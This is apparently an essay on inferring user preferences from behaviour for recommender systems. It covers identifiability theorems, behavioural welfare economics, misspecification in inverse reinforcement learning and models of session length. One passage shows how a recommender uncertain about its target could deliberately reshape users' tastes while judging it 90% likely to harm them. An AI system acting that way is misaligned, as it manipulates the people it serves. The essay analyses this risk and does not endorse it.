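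Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate explanations close to the simplest, at least if planners can read the code of the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three but allow mixtures, such as a user who acts from habit on weekdays and greed at weekends.

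Inference may still work when we restrict the decision rule. The theorem allows psychologically implausible planners, and in the gossip model a cap of 60% on impulse was enough to settle the reader's preference. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wishes and lapses all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and hope that a small set of these, with enough data, would settle the rest.

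Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In their example, a poker player, Alice, calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both motives lead to the same call, but through different steps. To use this evidence, an observer would need further assumptions about which steps in Alice's head represent money and which represent Bob.

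### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The most common normative assumption is that people do what is best by their own standards, apart from noise. This rules out habit and self-defeating behaviour. Under this assumption, preferences are easier to infer if people make some mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning to choose well. If we assume only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero in the long run, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each state. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the paper can bound the error in the estimated rewards, depending on how often the person visits each state. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) similarly finds that as people who respond to recommendations approach perfect rationality, an observer loses the ability to learn their utilities. Mistakes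 are informative here because the model assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

Preferences are harder to infer when users look ahead. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value to the user of action $a$ in state $s$, including everything that follows from it. In the models that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys, behaviour reveals only differences between these values, just as clicks in the logit model reveal only differences in utility. Each $Q$ depends on what the user enjoys, how patient they are and what they expect to happen. A user who skips the long report may find reports dull, may care little about being well informed next week, or may wrongly expect this one to be bad. All of these explanations remain possible even if the user departs from rationality only through noise. Researchers usually rule some of them out by assuming,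 for instance, that people's expectations are correct on average.

The larger difficulty is bias, since an observer who assumes that users are nearly rational will mistake the gossip reader's impulsive clicks for preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann think a less rigid approach is promising, in which the observer starts with a nearly rational decision rule and lets the data adjust it. But somebody still has to decide how much the rule may change, because without a limit it could become any rule at all.

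### Trusting some choices more than others

We could instead count only the choices people make in circumstances where they choose well. *Behavioral welfare economics* defends a presumption in favour of people's own choices about their lives, especially when they are sufficiently informed and unbiased. A platform that adopted this approach might give more weight to the films a user saves to a list on a quiet afternoon than to those that autoplay at midnight.

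Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start without deciding which circumstances are good. They describe a choice by the set of available options and an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but that an evaluator treats as irrelevant to the value of the options. Examples are the time of the choice, the order of the list and the default option. They define $x$ as *unambiguously chosen* over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the chooser never picks $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

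This relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose $x\,P^*\,y$, $y\,P^*\,z$ and $z\,P^*\,x$, and the person must choose one of the three. They couldn't choose any of them, because each is an option they never choose when a certain one of the others is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice the person makes.

Suppose a user always chooses the two-minute news summary over the long report, morning or night, from a list or a notification. The criterion then ranks the summary above the report. But if the same user plans each evening to read the report instead of gossip the next day, and then always clicks the gossip, the criterion can't rank the report against the gossip. It also can't rank the links in the original example, where the user picks gossip 80% of the time, unless we attribute the variation to the user's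 mood and count mood as part of what makes each link worth reading.

The criterion may also allow more than one answer. Bernheim and Rangel adapt an experiment in which a shopper picks strawberry jam when it is offered with any one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. They accept both jam and nothing as reasonable answers to what is best for this shopper. The same applies to a user who would pick a certain video over any single alternative but closes the app when shown thirty.

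Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices can guide judgements about welfare because they are choices, whether or not they reflect anything deeper. They don't try to recover a hidden utility, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply directly, but their approach still makes normative assumptions. One is that choices deserve respect, which rules out the self-defeating explanation by assumption. Another is about what counts as an ancillary condition.

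They also prove that their criterion approaches ordinary revealed preference as inconsistencies in behaviour become small. That may partly reassure a platform whose users choose much the same things in all circumstances, but a bias that operates in every circumstance produces no inconsistency. If a user clicks gossip over the report at every hour and in every layout, gossip ranks higher however much the user regrets it.

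Bernheim and Rangel propose resolving conflicts between choices by removing suspect ones, which people make while misperceiving their options. The cause might be a lapse of attention or memory, or a wrong forecast. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left and step in front of a car. Nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit, and they choose differently when they notice the traffic. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a suspect choice that the person's other choices contradict. Brain research or a simple test of what the person knew can provide evidence that a choice is suspect.

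This gives a platform a principled reason to discount clickbait, since a user who clicks on a misleading thumbnail expects a different video. The gossip reader is a harder case, because they know what the gossip is like and click anyway.

### Is there a rational self to recover?

Many behavioural economists treat such choices as errors too, and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

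In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and asked what price they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Already owning a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, so the difference seems irrational, but it doesn't tell us which figure is wrong.

Infante and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, an imaginary person who has Joe's feelings but none of his limits of intelligence, memory, information or willpower. They think the display could still affect SuperReasoner's choice. He knows everything about the pleasure of the cake and the health benefits of the fruit, but no rule of reasoning determines how to weigh one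 against the other. If the balance is undetermined, he makes no error by following his inclination, which depends on the display.

A ranked feed is a cafeteria of this kind because it always puts something at the top. If a user has no settled preference between two videos, clicking on the higher one is not a mistake, and no amount of data will show which one they prefer. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function, which exists but stays hidden, a complete ranking may not exist here. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, people who pay more than necessary have presumably made a mistake. But price ranks those options objectively, and nothing similar ranks cake and fruit.

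The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can often tell what someone prefers without assuming they have an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, that is evidence that he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had been unable to afford it at the counter, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit.

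A defender could also drop the inner agent and define Joe's real preferences as those he would have if his attitudes were made coherent with as little change as possible. Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this means eating fruit. He would be coherent if he chose the fruit, but equally coherent if he relaxed his intention for the day and had the cake. Deciding which change is smaller takes a further judgement.

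*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles: consumer sovereignty, and the idea that the preferences that matter for welfare should not vary with irrelevant context. If choices do vary with such context, anyone who insists on stable preferences will have to overrule some of those choices.

I think Infante and colleagues are right that context-dependent choices alone are not evidence of error. But that doesn't mean users never have settled preferences. Someone who says the same thing about gossip on tired evenings and rested mornings, before and after reading it, has given us much more evidence of a settled preference than Joe has.

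### Why should system 2 count?

Kleinberg and colleagues favour the forward-looking system 2 over the impulsive system 1 when the two disagree. Suppose a late-night video brings 5 units of enjoyment now and 8 units of tiredness tomorrow, and the user gives half weight to everything after the present moment. At midnight the video is worth $5 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 8 = 1$, so the user watches it. The day before, both effects are in the future and the video is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(5 - 8) = -1.5$, so the user plans not to watch it.

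A natural reason to side with the planner is that the planner gives the enjoyment and the tiredness equal weight. Bernheim and Rangel note that someone could equally well hold that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment, and overintellectualise it from a distance. Asking the user which choice should count doesn't settle the matter, because the user has to answer before midnight, at a distance from the reward, which makes the answer one more choice of the disputed type. We could ask whether that answer should count, but the same question would arise about each further answer, with no obvious place to stop.

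Bernheim and Rangel do find one argument for the long view that relies only on choices. If we count only decisions in which a person fixes a whole plan at once, and ignore plans made in stages, then the best plan is the one the person prefers at the start. When the first period is short, this is close to the patient, long-run view. Only the preference at the start counts because the whole plan is open only then; by midnight, for example, a person can no longer choose what to do at nine o'clock. The argument therefore supports the planner's preference because it came first, whether or not the planner is wiser.

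Choosing in advance doesn't remove the influence of the moment either. Infante and colleagues describe a study by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks, even when the delivery time was the same. Infante and colleagues also see no reason why system 2 should have a complete set of preferences of its own. System 1 evolved earlier and can produce fairly sensible behaviour unaided, and system 2 may have developed mainly to help it with difficult problems. In a later exchange with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Sugden adds that people's judgements of what makes them better off also vary with context, so those judgements can't be used to decide which context to trust.

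The best case for system 2 may be that it takes account of drawbacks that system 1 ignores. That gives a platform a reason to respect a limit the user has set, particularly if the user sets it repeatedly and in different moods, but a weaker reason to overrule a user who enjoys gossip and has set no limit. Infante and colleagues use the example of a parent who rations a small child's chocolate. The parent may be right to do it, but the child is not mistaken to want something that really is pleasant. Likewise, a platform that hides gossip for a user's own good should not claim to be carrying out the user's wishes.

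### When recommendations change preferences

All these proposals treat the user's preferences as fixed, but a feed may also change them. Suppose a user mostly reads news in January, but after two months of gossip recommendations clicks on almost nothing but gossip. The user's tastes may have changed, so that the feed now suits them, or the user may still value news and click on gossip out of a habit the feed has trained.

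Armstrong and Mindermann give every situation a second version, in which a system has altered the person's behaviour to suit a different reward function. One explanation compatible with the behaviour is that the person is rational throughout and their reward function changes with the alteration. Another is that their reward function stays the same and the system has overridden it. Both predict the same behaviour before and after the alteration, so behavioural data can't show which is correct.

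One proposal is to call an action an override if it puts people in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by their original reward function. This definition is precise for anyone who already knows that function, but it has no neutral baseline. Leaving a somewhat irrational person alone therefore also counts as an override, because the person could have done better.

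Uncertainty about the target can also give a recommender a motive to change it. Suppose a user watches ten videos in an evening, each worth at most 1. By the user's present tastes the best feed is worth 5. The recommender could instead cultivate a taste for something very easy to supply, giving an evening worth 10 by the new tastes and 4.5 by the old ones. If the recommender thinks there is a 10% chance that the new tastes are the right standard, it expects

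$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 4.5 = 5.05$$

from changing the user, which is slightly more than the 5 it gets from leaving the user alone. It will therefore change the user's tastes, even though it is 90% sure that this makes the user worse off.

A platform could avoid this by always serving the preferences people had when they arrived, but it would then be treating every acquired taste as damage, including a love of jazz that someone developed entirely through good recommendations. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, point out that standard decision theory assumes settled values, while people are often unsure of theirs. They prove that under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values before choosing has positive expected utility. A recommender that helps users do this may serve them well even though it changes what they want.

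Given suitable assumptions about how users decide, behavioural data can identify both what they wanted in January and what they wanted in March. Which of the two a recommender should serve is a separate, normative question. One cautious answer adapts Bernheim and Rangel's criterion by treating the user's history with the feed as an ancillary condition, so that the platform would act only on rankings that hold in both months. If the user preferred the news summary to the long report in both, the platform could show the summary first, but it would have no ranking of gossip against news.

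## How far does a wrong model of irrationality mislead?

Any decision rule that a platform assumes will be wrong in places, so it matters whether a small error in the rule causes small or large errors in the inferred preferences. Most work on this comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour in tasks where one action affects what happens later. Researchers in this field mostly use simulated agents in mazes and driving games, because they can set the true rewards themselves and compare them with the inferred ones.

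### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the assumed decision rule as a function $f$ and the real one as $g$. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the user's true reward function is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward function $R_h$ that explains this policy under the assumed rule:

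$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The assumed rule is *misspecified* if $f$ and $g$ differ. It is robust to the error if every $R_h$ that fits is close enough to $R^*$. Under the weaker of two standards, "close enough" means that $R_h$ and $R^*$ have the same optimal policies. The stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, including policies that choose at random, so it also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between options.

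| Assumed rule | What is wrong with it | Same best policy? | Same ranking of policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Only the noise level | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann | Something else, but the user still takes the best action most often | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Boltzmann | The user's most frequent action is not the best one | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Perfect optimality | Anything | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
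| Any of these | How much the user discounts the future, or what follows from each action | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The first row agrees with the logit model, where a wrong noise scale only rescales utilities. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for rewards that a learner carries over to new environments. An example of the second row is a user who clicks a news summary 50% of the time, gossip 30% and a long report 20%, but who prefers the report to the gossip. A Boltzmann learner correctly ranks the summary first but wrongly ranks the gossip above the report. In the third row, the learner gets even the favourite wrong, as with the gossip reader who would rather read the report.

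The last row is more surprising, since an observer can rarely know exactly how patient someone is. Suppose the report is better than gossip by $a$ tonight and by $m$ tomorrow, and the user gives tomorrow a weight of $\delta$. The user's clicks then depend only on $a + \delta m$. Suppose also that the true weight is 0.90 and that $a + \delta m$ equals 0.5 units of noise, so the user picks the report 62% of the time. A platform that assumes a weight of 0.91 could infer that $m = 100$ and $a = -90.5$, because $-90.5 + 0.91 \times 100 = 0.5$. If an engineer later corrects the weight to 0.90 but keeps the learned rewards, the report's calculated advantage becomes $-0.5$ and the platform switches to recommending gossip.

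The clicks fit $m = 100$ and $m = 1$ equally well, so the platform can protect against this only by limiting the rewards it considers. If it rules out rewards in which tomorrow's effect is larger than 10, the same mistake about patience shifts the advantage by at most 0.1, too little to reverse the recommendation. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove such failures, provided the true reward function satisfies the restriction.

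In a sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine how large the errors can be. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for identical rankings of policies, to 1, for opposite rankings. They find no guarantee that the error will be below 0.5, however small the mistake about discounting or the consequences of actions. If reward functions are pictured as arrows, a distance of 0.5 is a 60-degree angle between them.

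They also prove that no continuous decision rule, Boltzmann included, can guarantee a small error when the observed choice probabilities are slightly off. Under the Boltzmann rule, a user who clicks A over B 50.1% of the time and one who does so 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, so a shift of 0.2 percentage points produces the largest possible error. However, this error measure ignores how strong a preference is. Confusing the two options would hardly harm a user who is nearly indifferent, but it would harm one who cares a lot and clicks very erratically.

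### Worst cases and typical cases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that, in tasks with continuous actions, they can construct for any set of observations a person whose behaviour is almost identical to the assumed model but whose true reward parameters are very far from the inferred ones. In their example, the person follows the model except under certain extreme preferences, when they are a billion times more drawn to a tiny range of actions around the one the learner happened to record. A comparable user would choose normally except for an extreme attraction to the exact videos in the platform's log.

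The encouraging result excludes people like that. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the estimate, and $D$ the average divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that measures how sharply choices depend on the reward. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the rewards. The result requires that a correct model would identify the rewards uniquely. It also requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this.

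The bound can also be very loose. Suppose there are five actions with rewards of at most 1, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the true one is 0.9. The formula for short-sighted people then limits the divergence $D$ to 900. For comparison, $D$ is about 14 for a model that gives a one-in-a-million chance to an action the person always takes.

So the case for optimism rests mainly on their experiments. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and often crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play, then changed the assumed model of the player step by step from a near-perfect pilot to that imitation. As the model improved, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred position. But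 the learner had to infer only the pad's horizontal position, a single number, whereas a platform has to estimate a user's utilities for thousands of items.

### When irrationality helps

A learner can also be wrong about the kind of bias, which is usually a larger error than misjudging its strength. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of imperfect decision making, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used 20 random environments, each with ten states and 64 possible reward functions, and computed exactly what an ideal learner would believe after watching up to 30 actions.

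When the learner had the correct decision rule, it could infer more about the rewards from seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at some strength of each, than from perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, in which losses count for more than gains. A rational agent often does the same thing under quite different rewards, but when an agent's mistakes depend on the stakes, its behaviour also shows how strong its preferences are.

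In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a short-sighted driver's behavior revealed more about its reward function than a far-sighted driver's did. The far-sighted driver, who planned seven steps ahead, merged in much the same way under all four. The short-sighted driver, who planned three steps ahead, left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough. The learner's average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, was 1.383 for the far-sighted driver and 0.690 for the short-sighted one. The learner therefore typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50% for the short-sighted driver and about 25% for the far-sighted one, which is no better than guessing among four.

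The advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong rule. When it treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one maze, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it cannot see a better one farther away, and the learner infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good. Each further step towards the nearby reward makes the learner more confident in this error. With four possibilities, a learner that considers them equally likely has a log loss of 1.39, while one that gives the truth a probability of 1% has a log loss of 4.6.

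A roughly correct rule was often enough to avoid this. A learner given the kind of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better than the Boltzmann one.

### Learning the decision rule from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could work out the bias for itself. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's actions. The impossibility theorem rules this out without assumptions, so they made two. They assumed that the person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person's rewards are known in some of those tasks or that the person is close to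 optimal. When they assumed near-optimality, they first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour.

The experiments used 8,000 demonstrations in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares in each maze. When some rewards were known, they were known for 7,000 of the demonstrations. The twelve simulated people were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, each with and without noise. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

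| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect optimality | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the rule from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the rule, starting from optimality | 86.4% |
| Learn the rule with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last method predicted behaviour best. For an optimal demonstrator, it correctly predicted 72.4% of actions in new mazes, against 63.6% for the method that started from optimality, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. A platform that chose between user models by how well they predicted clicks would therefore have picked one that was bad at inferring what users prefer.

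Learning the rule itself lowered the score, because the network was only an approximate planner. An exact model of the optimal demonstrator scored 98.1%, while the two successful learning methods scored 86.9% and 88.5%. Without noise, the exact model still scored above 96% when the demonstrator was in fact overconfident, underconfident or a hyperbolic discounter. Adding noise to the overconfident demonstrator cut the score to 8.7%. The high scores are partly due to an easy test, because a planner only has to find the best square and stay there, so errors about the other squares barely affect the score.

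A platform might have something like a task with known rewards. When a user searches for a particular film, the platform knows what they want and can record how often something else distracts them. To use that record to interpret what the user chooses while scrolling, the platform would have to assume that they are equally distractible in both cases. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a constant decision rule strong, since people may have different habits for different tasks.

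### Why the results differ

These results are compatible because they concern different errors and different ranges of possible rewards. In the example about patience, a wrong weight on tomorrow shifts the report's inferred advantage by the size of the mistake times $m$. If $m$ is at most 1 and the weight is off by 0.01, the shift is negligible, which resembles the cases that Hong and colleagues tested. If the weight is off by 0.8, the shift can reverse a preference of 0.5 even with $m$ at most 1, which resembles what happens when Chan and colleagues give the learner the wrong kind of bias. If $m$ has no limit, any mistake can reverse the preference, as in the theorems of Skalse and Abate.

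The studies also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use, because utilities of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close by that measure but imply opposite choices. The objection matters most when small differences in utility decide what the platform shows.

Improving the decision rule is therefore worthwhile once other evidence has narrowed down both the possible rewards and the possible biases. The optimistic results don't cover the gossip reader, who clicks most often on something other than what they prefer. Modeling this reader as Boltzmann-rational is a large error about the kind of bias they have.

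### What has changed since 2025

Recent work has mostly relaxed one assumption at a time. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) allows much more flexible reward functions, which avoids errors from modelling people's values too simply, but keeps the logit formula as the decision rule. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) changes the decision rule instead. A learner that assumes people maximise expected utility may conclude that a cautious person who avoids a gamble dislikes the prize. In a simulated navigation task, a learner that modelled attitudes to risk recovered rewards with lower regret, though nobody has yet tested it on people.

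*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on training language models from human feedback, varies the assumed rationality $\beta$ from one response to another, lowering it to give suspect judgements less weight. As long as $\beta$ stays positive, each judgement still counts in favour of the option the person picked, so this can weaken a shared bias but not reverse it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead trains people and adjusts the wording of questions to make people's answers fit the preference model.

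Sometimes a choice looks irrational because the data omit something the person knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to the recorded information that would make someone's actions optimal. Their motivating case is medicine, where a doctor may have seen something that was never recorded. Similarly, a user who skips an acclaimed film may have already watched it on another service.

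Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can detect a bias at all. Their simulated user tries options repeatedly and learns from experience which are good, while the observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option is good with probability $\mu$, and the user perceives a good experience as good with probability $u$ and a bad one as good with probability $v$. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user for whom the option is good with probability

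$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

These two users are observationally equivalent. But an observer who misses the bias may still find the favourite, because $\nu$ rises with $\mu$ whenever $u > v$, so the options keep their order. Confirmation bias is more harmful, because a user who discounts bad experiences with an option they already believe in may stay with a worse option for ever. Whether an observer can detect this from choices alone is an open question.

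### Rushed choices on real platforms

There is less evidence from people using recommender systems. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) compared algorithms trained on hasty choices with algorithms trained on careful ones. In the first experiment, 981 people each picked four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned the recommenders names that suggested a race and gender. In half the conditions, they rushed participants by giving them five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds. In the other half, they gave participants fifteen minutes and told them this was plenty.

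Participants favoured films recommended by someone of their own group by 1.4 percentage points when unhurried and 3.1 when rushed. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices and tested both on the same held-out people. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 slots higher than the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one slot higher.

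A second experiment, with 753 white men, complicates this. Their choices showed no statistically significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller with time pressure (0.5 points) than without it (0.8). Yet the gap in the algorithms' rankings was 3.3 slots with time pressure and 1.9 without. Ranking can magnify a slight average difference, because the film with the higher predicted click rate always goes ahead of an otherwise equal one. But since the rushed choices were not measurably more biased, haste is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the algorithms.

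The researchers also audited Facebook. They asked 662 American users to rate posts by friends among the first 60 items in their News Feed, and found that posts by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 slots higher than equally wanted posts by friends of other races. Among 200 users in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 slots. They detected no such gap in People You May Know, the feature that suggests new friends, whom users say they choose more deliberately. For a smaller American group, they also compared ratings with behaviour. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on.

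The Facebook comparison doesn't isolate haste, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways. Users also rated different things, since they said how much they wanted to see a post but how *familiar* they were with a suggested friend. The film experiment is better controlled because the names were random, but its result has another possible explanation. Tastes in film vary by race and gender, so a name carries a little information about whether a viewer will like the film. Someone with no time to read reviews has more reason to rely on the name. Agan and colleagues reply that the name would then also matter when people weren't hurried, but people who have read the reviews need it less.

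The study also cannot establish which choices reflect true preferences. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they call deliberate choices "preferences" for convenience. If we assume that deliberate choices reflect what people truly prefer, the first experiment is good evidence that an algorithm trained on hasty behaviour serves people less well. Without that normative assumption, the experiment shows only that the conditions in which people choose affect what an algorithm learns about them.

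They also suggest that platforms that record several kinds of behaviour compare a more automatic one with a less automatic one, and extrapolate to a choice with no automatic bias. Suppose the gossip reader chooses gossip over the report 80% of the time when clicking and 60% of the time when saving links for later. In the logit model with equal noise, gossip's advantage is 1.39 in clicks and 0.41 in saves. If saving carries half the bias of clicking, the bias in clicks is 1.96 and the user prefers the report by 0.57. If saving carries a quarter of it, the bias is 1.31 and the user prefers gossip by 0.08. The inferred preference reverses when saving carries about 29% of the bias of clicking, and the model fits the clicks and saves equally well above and below that figure.

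## Does a longer session mean a happier user?

Besides clicks and saves on single items, a platform records how long each visit lasts, and engineers often treat a long visit as a good sign. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that users come back sooner after longer sessions. The median difference in return time between sessions above and below 20 minutes is about 2.7 hours. The paper describes a chain from deeper actions to longer sessions, faster return and better retention. This evidence is observational and doesn't show that users were glad they stayed.

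Kleinberg and colleagues ask what a platform can learn from session length when a user's impulsive system 1 shares control with a forward-looking system 2. They assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy. The model therefore excludes the deliberate design of addictive platforms, for which the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable, according to Brookings (2026). In the model, a well-meaning platform can harm users just by misreading how long they stay.

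### Wanted and unwanted items

The user sees items one at a time. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth $v$ to it on average. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which would have been worth $W$. After every item, system 2 stays interested with probability $q$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the *span* of the content. Once system 2 loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.

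System 1 reacts faster than system 2. With probability $p$, the *moreishness* of the content, an item makes system 1 go on to the next one, regardless of what system 2 would choose. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. A user who has had enough can therefore leave only after an item that doesn't trigger system 1.

This divides a session into a wanted phase and an unwanted phase. The wanted phase lasts until system 2 loses interest, which takes $1/(1-q)$ items on average. The unwanted phase lasts as long as system 1 keeps going, for an average of $p/(1-p)$ items, and it has no items at all if the last wanted one did not hook system 1. A wanted item brings a net gain of $v - W$ and an unwanted one a loss of $W$, so the expected length $T$ and utility $S$ of a session are

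$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It correctly anticipates both phases and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

If $p$ is zero, there is no unwanted phase, so only a longer span can make one session longer than another among items of equal value. In that case, a longer session means a happier user. When $p$ is above zero, the extra time may come from either phase.

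### Two users with identical sessions

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a platform can't tell these cases apart from behaviour within a session. A stronger result, which they do not state, follows from a step in one of their proofs. Let $X$ be the number of wanted items and $Y$ the number of unwanted items plus one. These are independent geometric variables, with

$$P(X = k) = (1-q)\,q^{k-1}, \qquad P(Y = k) = (1-p)\,p^{k-1},$$

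and $T + 1 = X + Y$. Since the order of addition makes no difference, swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the entire distribution of session lengths unchanged. Suppose $v = 3.5$ and $W = 1$:

| | Interested user | Hooked user |
|---|---|---|
| Moreishness $p$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Span $q$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Wanted items, on average | 5 | 2 |
| Unwanted items, on average | 1 | 4 |
| Expected session length | 6 | 6 |
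| Expected utility | 11.5 | 1 |

Both users give up six items' worth of time. In return, the interested user gets $5 \times 3.5 = 17.5$ and the hooked user gets 7. Their session lengths have the same distribution, with 10% of sessions ending after one item, 13% after two, and so on. The platform therefore could not tell which user it has, however many sessions it recorded.

If the model is right, the session lengths do narrow the parameters to these two pairs. The platform can learn very little about $v$ from them, because $v$ affects only whether the user visits. The hooked user would stay away if $v$ were below 3, and the interested user only if it were below 1.2. A platform that knew $v$ was 2 could therefore infer from a visit that the user is the interested one. The visit distinguishes the two users here, though its length doesn't, because system 2 decides whether to visit.

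The problem is the data, since preferences can sometimes be identified even when two systems drive choices. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) model choices from menus. With a fixed probability, system 2 chooses its highest-ranked item. Otherwise system 1 chooses by Luce's rule, so each item's chance of being chosen is proportional to its pull. They prove that choices from menus of two and three items identify that fixed probability, system 2's ranking and the items' relative pulls.

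Suppose system 2 takes control 30% of the time and ranks the news summary first, the long report second and gossip last, while system 1 is three times as likely to pick gossip as either of the others. With all three on screen, the user picks gossip 42% of the time and the report 14%. Without the summary, gossip leads by only 52.5% to 47.5%. The report gains so much because system 2's picks move to it, which shows that system 2 prefers the report to gossip even though the user clicks gossip more often on both screens. This inference requires system 1 to obey Luce's rule exactly, and near-duplicate items are enough to break that rule.

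### Why engagement can rise until the user quits

A platform controls the hidden numbers $p$, $q$ and $v$ only indirectly, by choosing features it can observe, such as topic and format. Each choice produces some combination of the three numbers, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the *content manifold*. They compare some manifolds to salad and others to junk food. The platform moves around the manifold by running experiments and keeps the changes that lengthen sessions.

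Suppose $q = 0.5$ and $W = 1$, and the platform tries increasingly moreish content. On one manifold, an item's value stays at 3, while on another it rises with moreishness, following $v = 3 + 2p$.

| Moreishness $p$ | Length if the user visits | Utility, $v = 3$ | Utility, $v = 3 + 2p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
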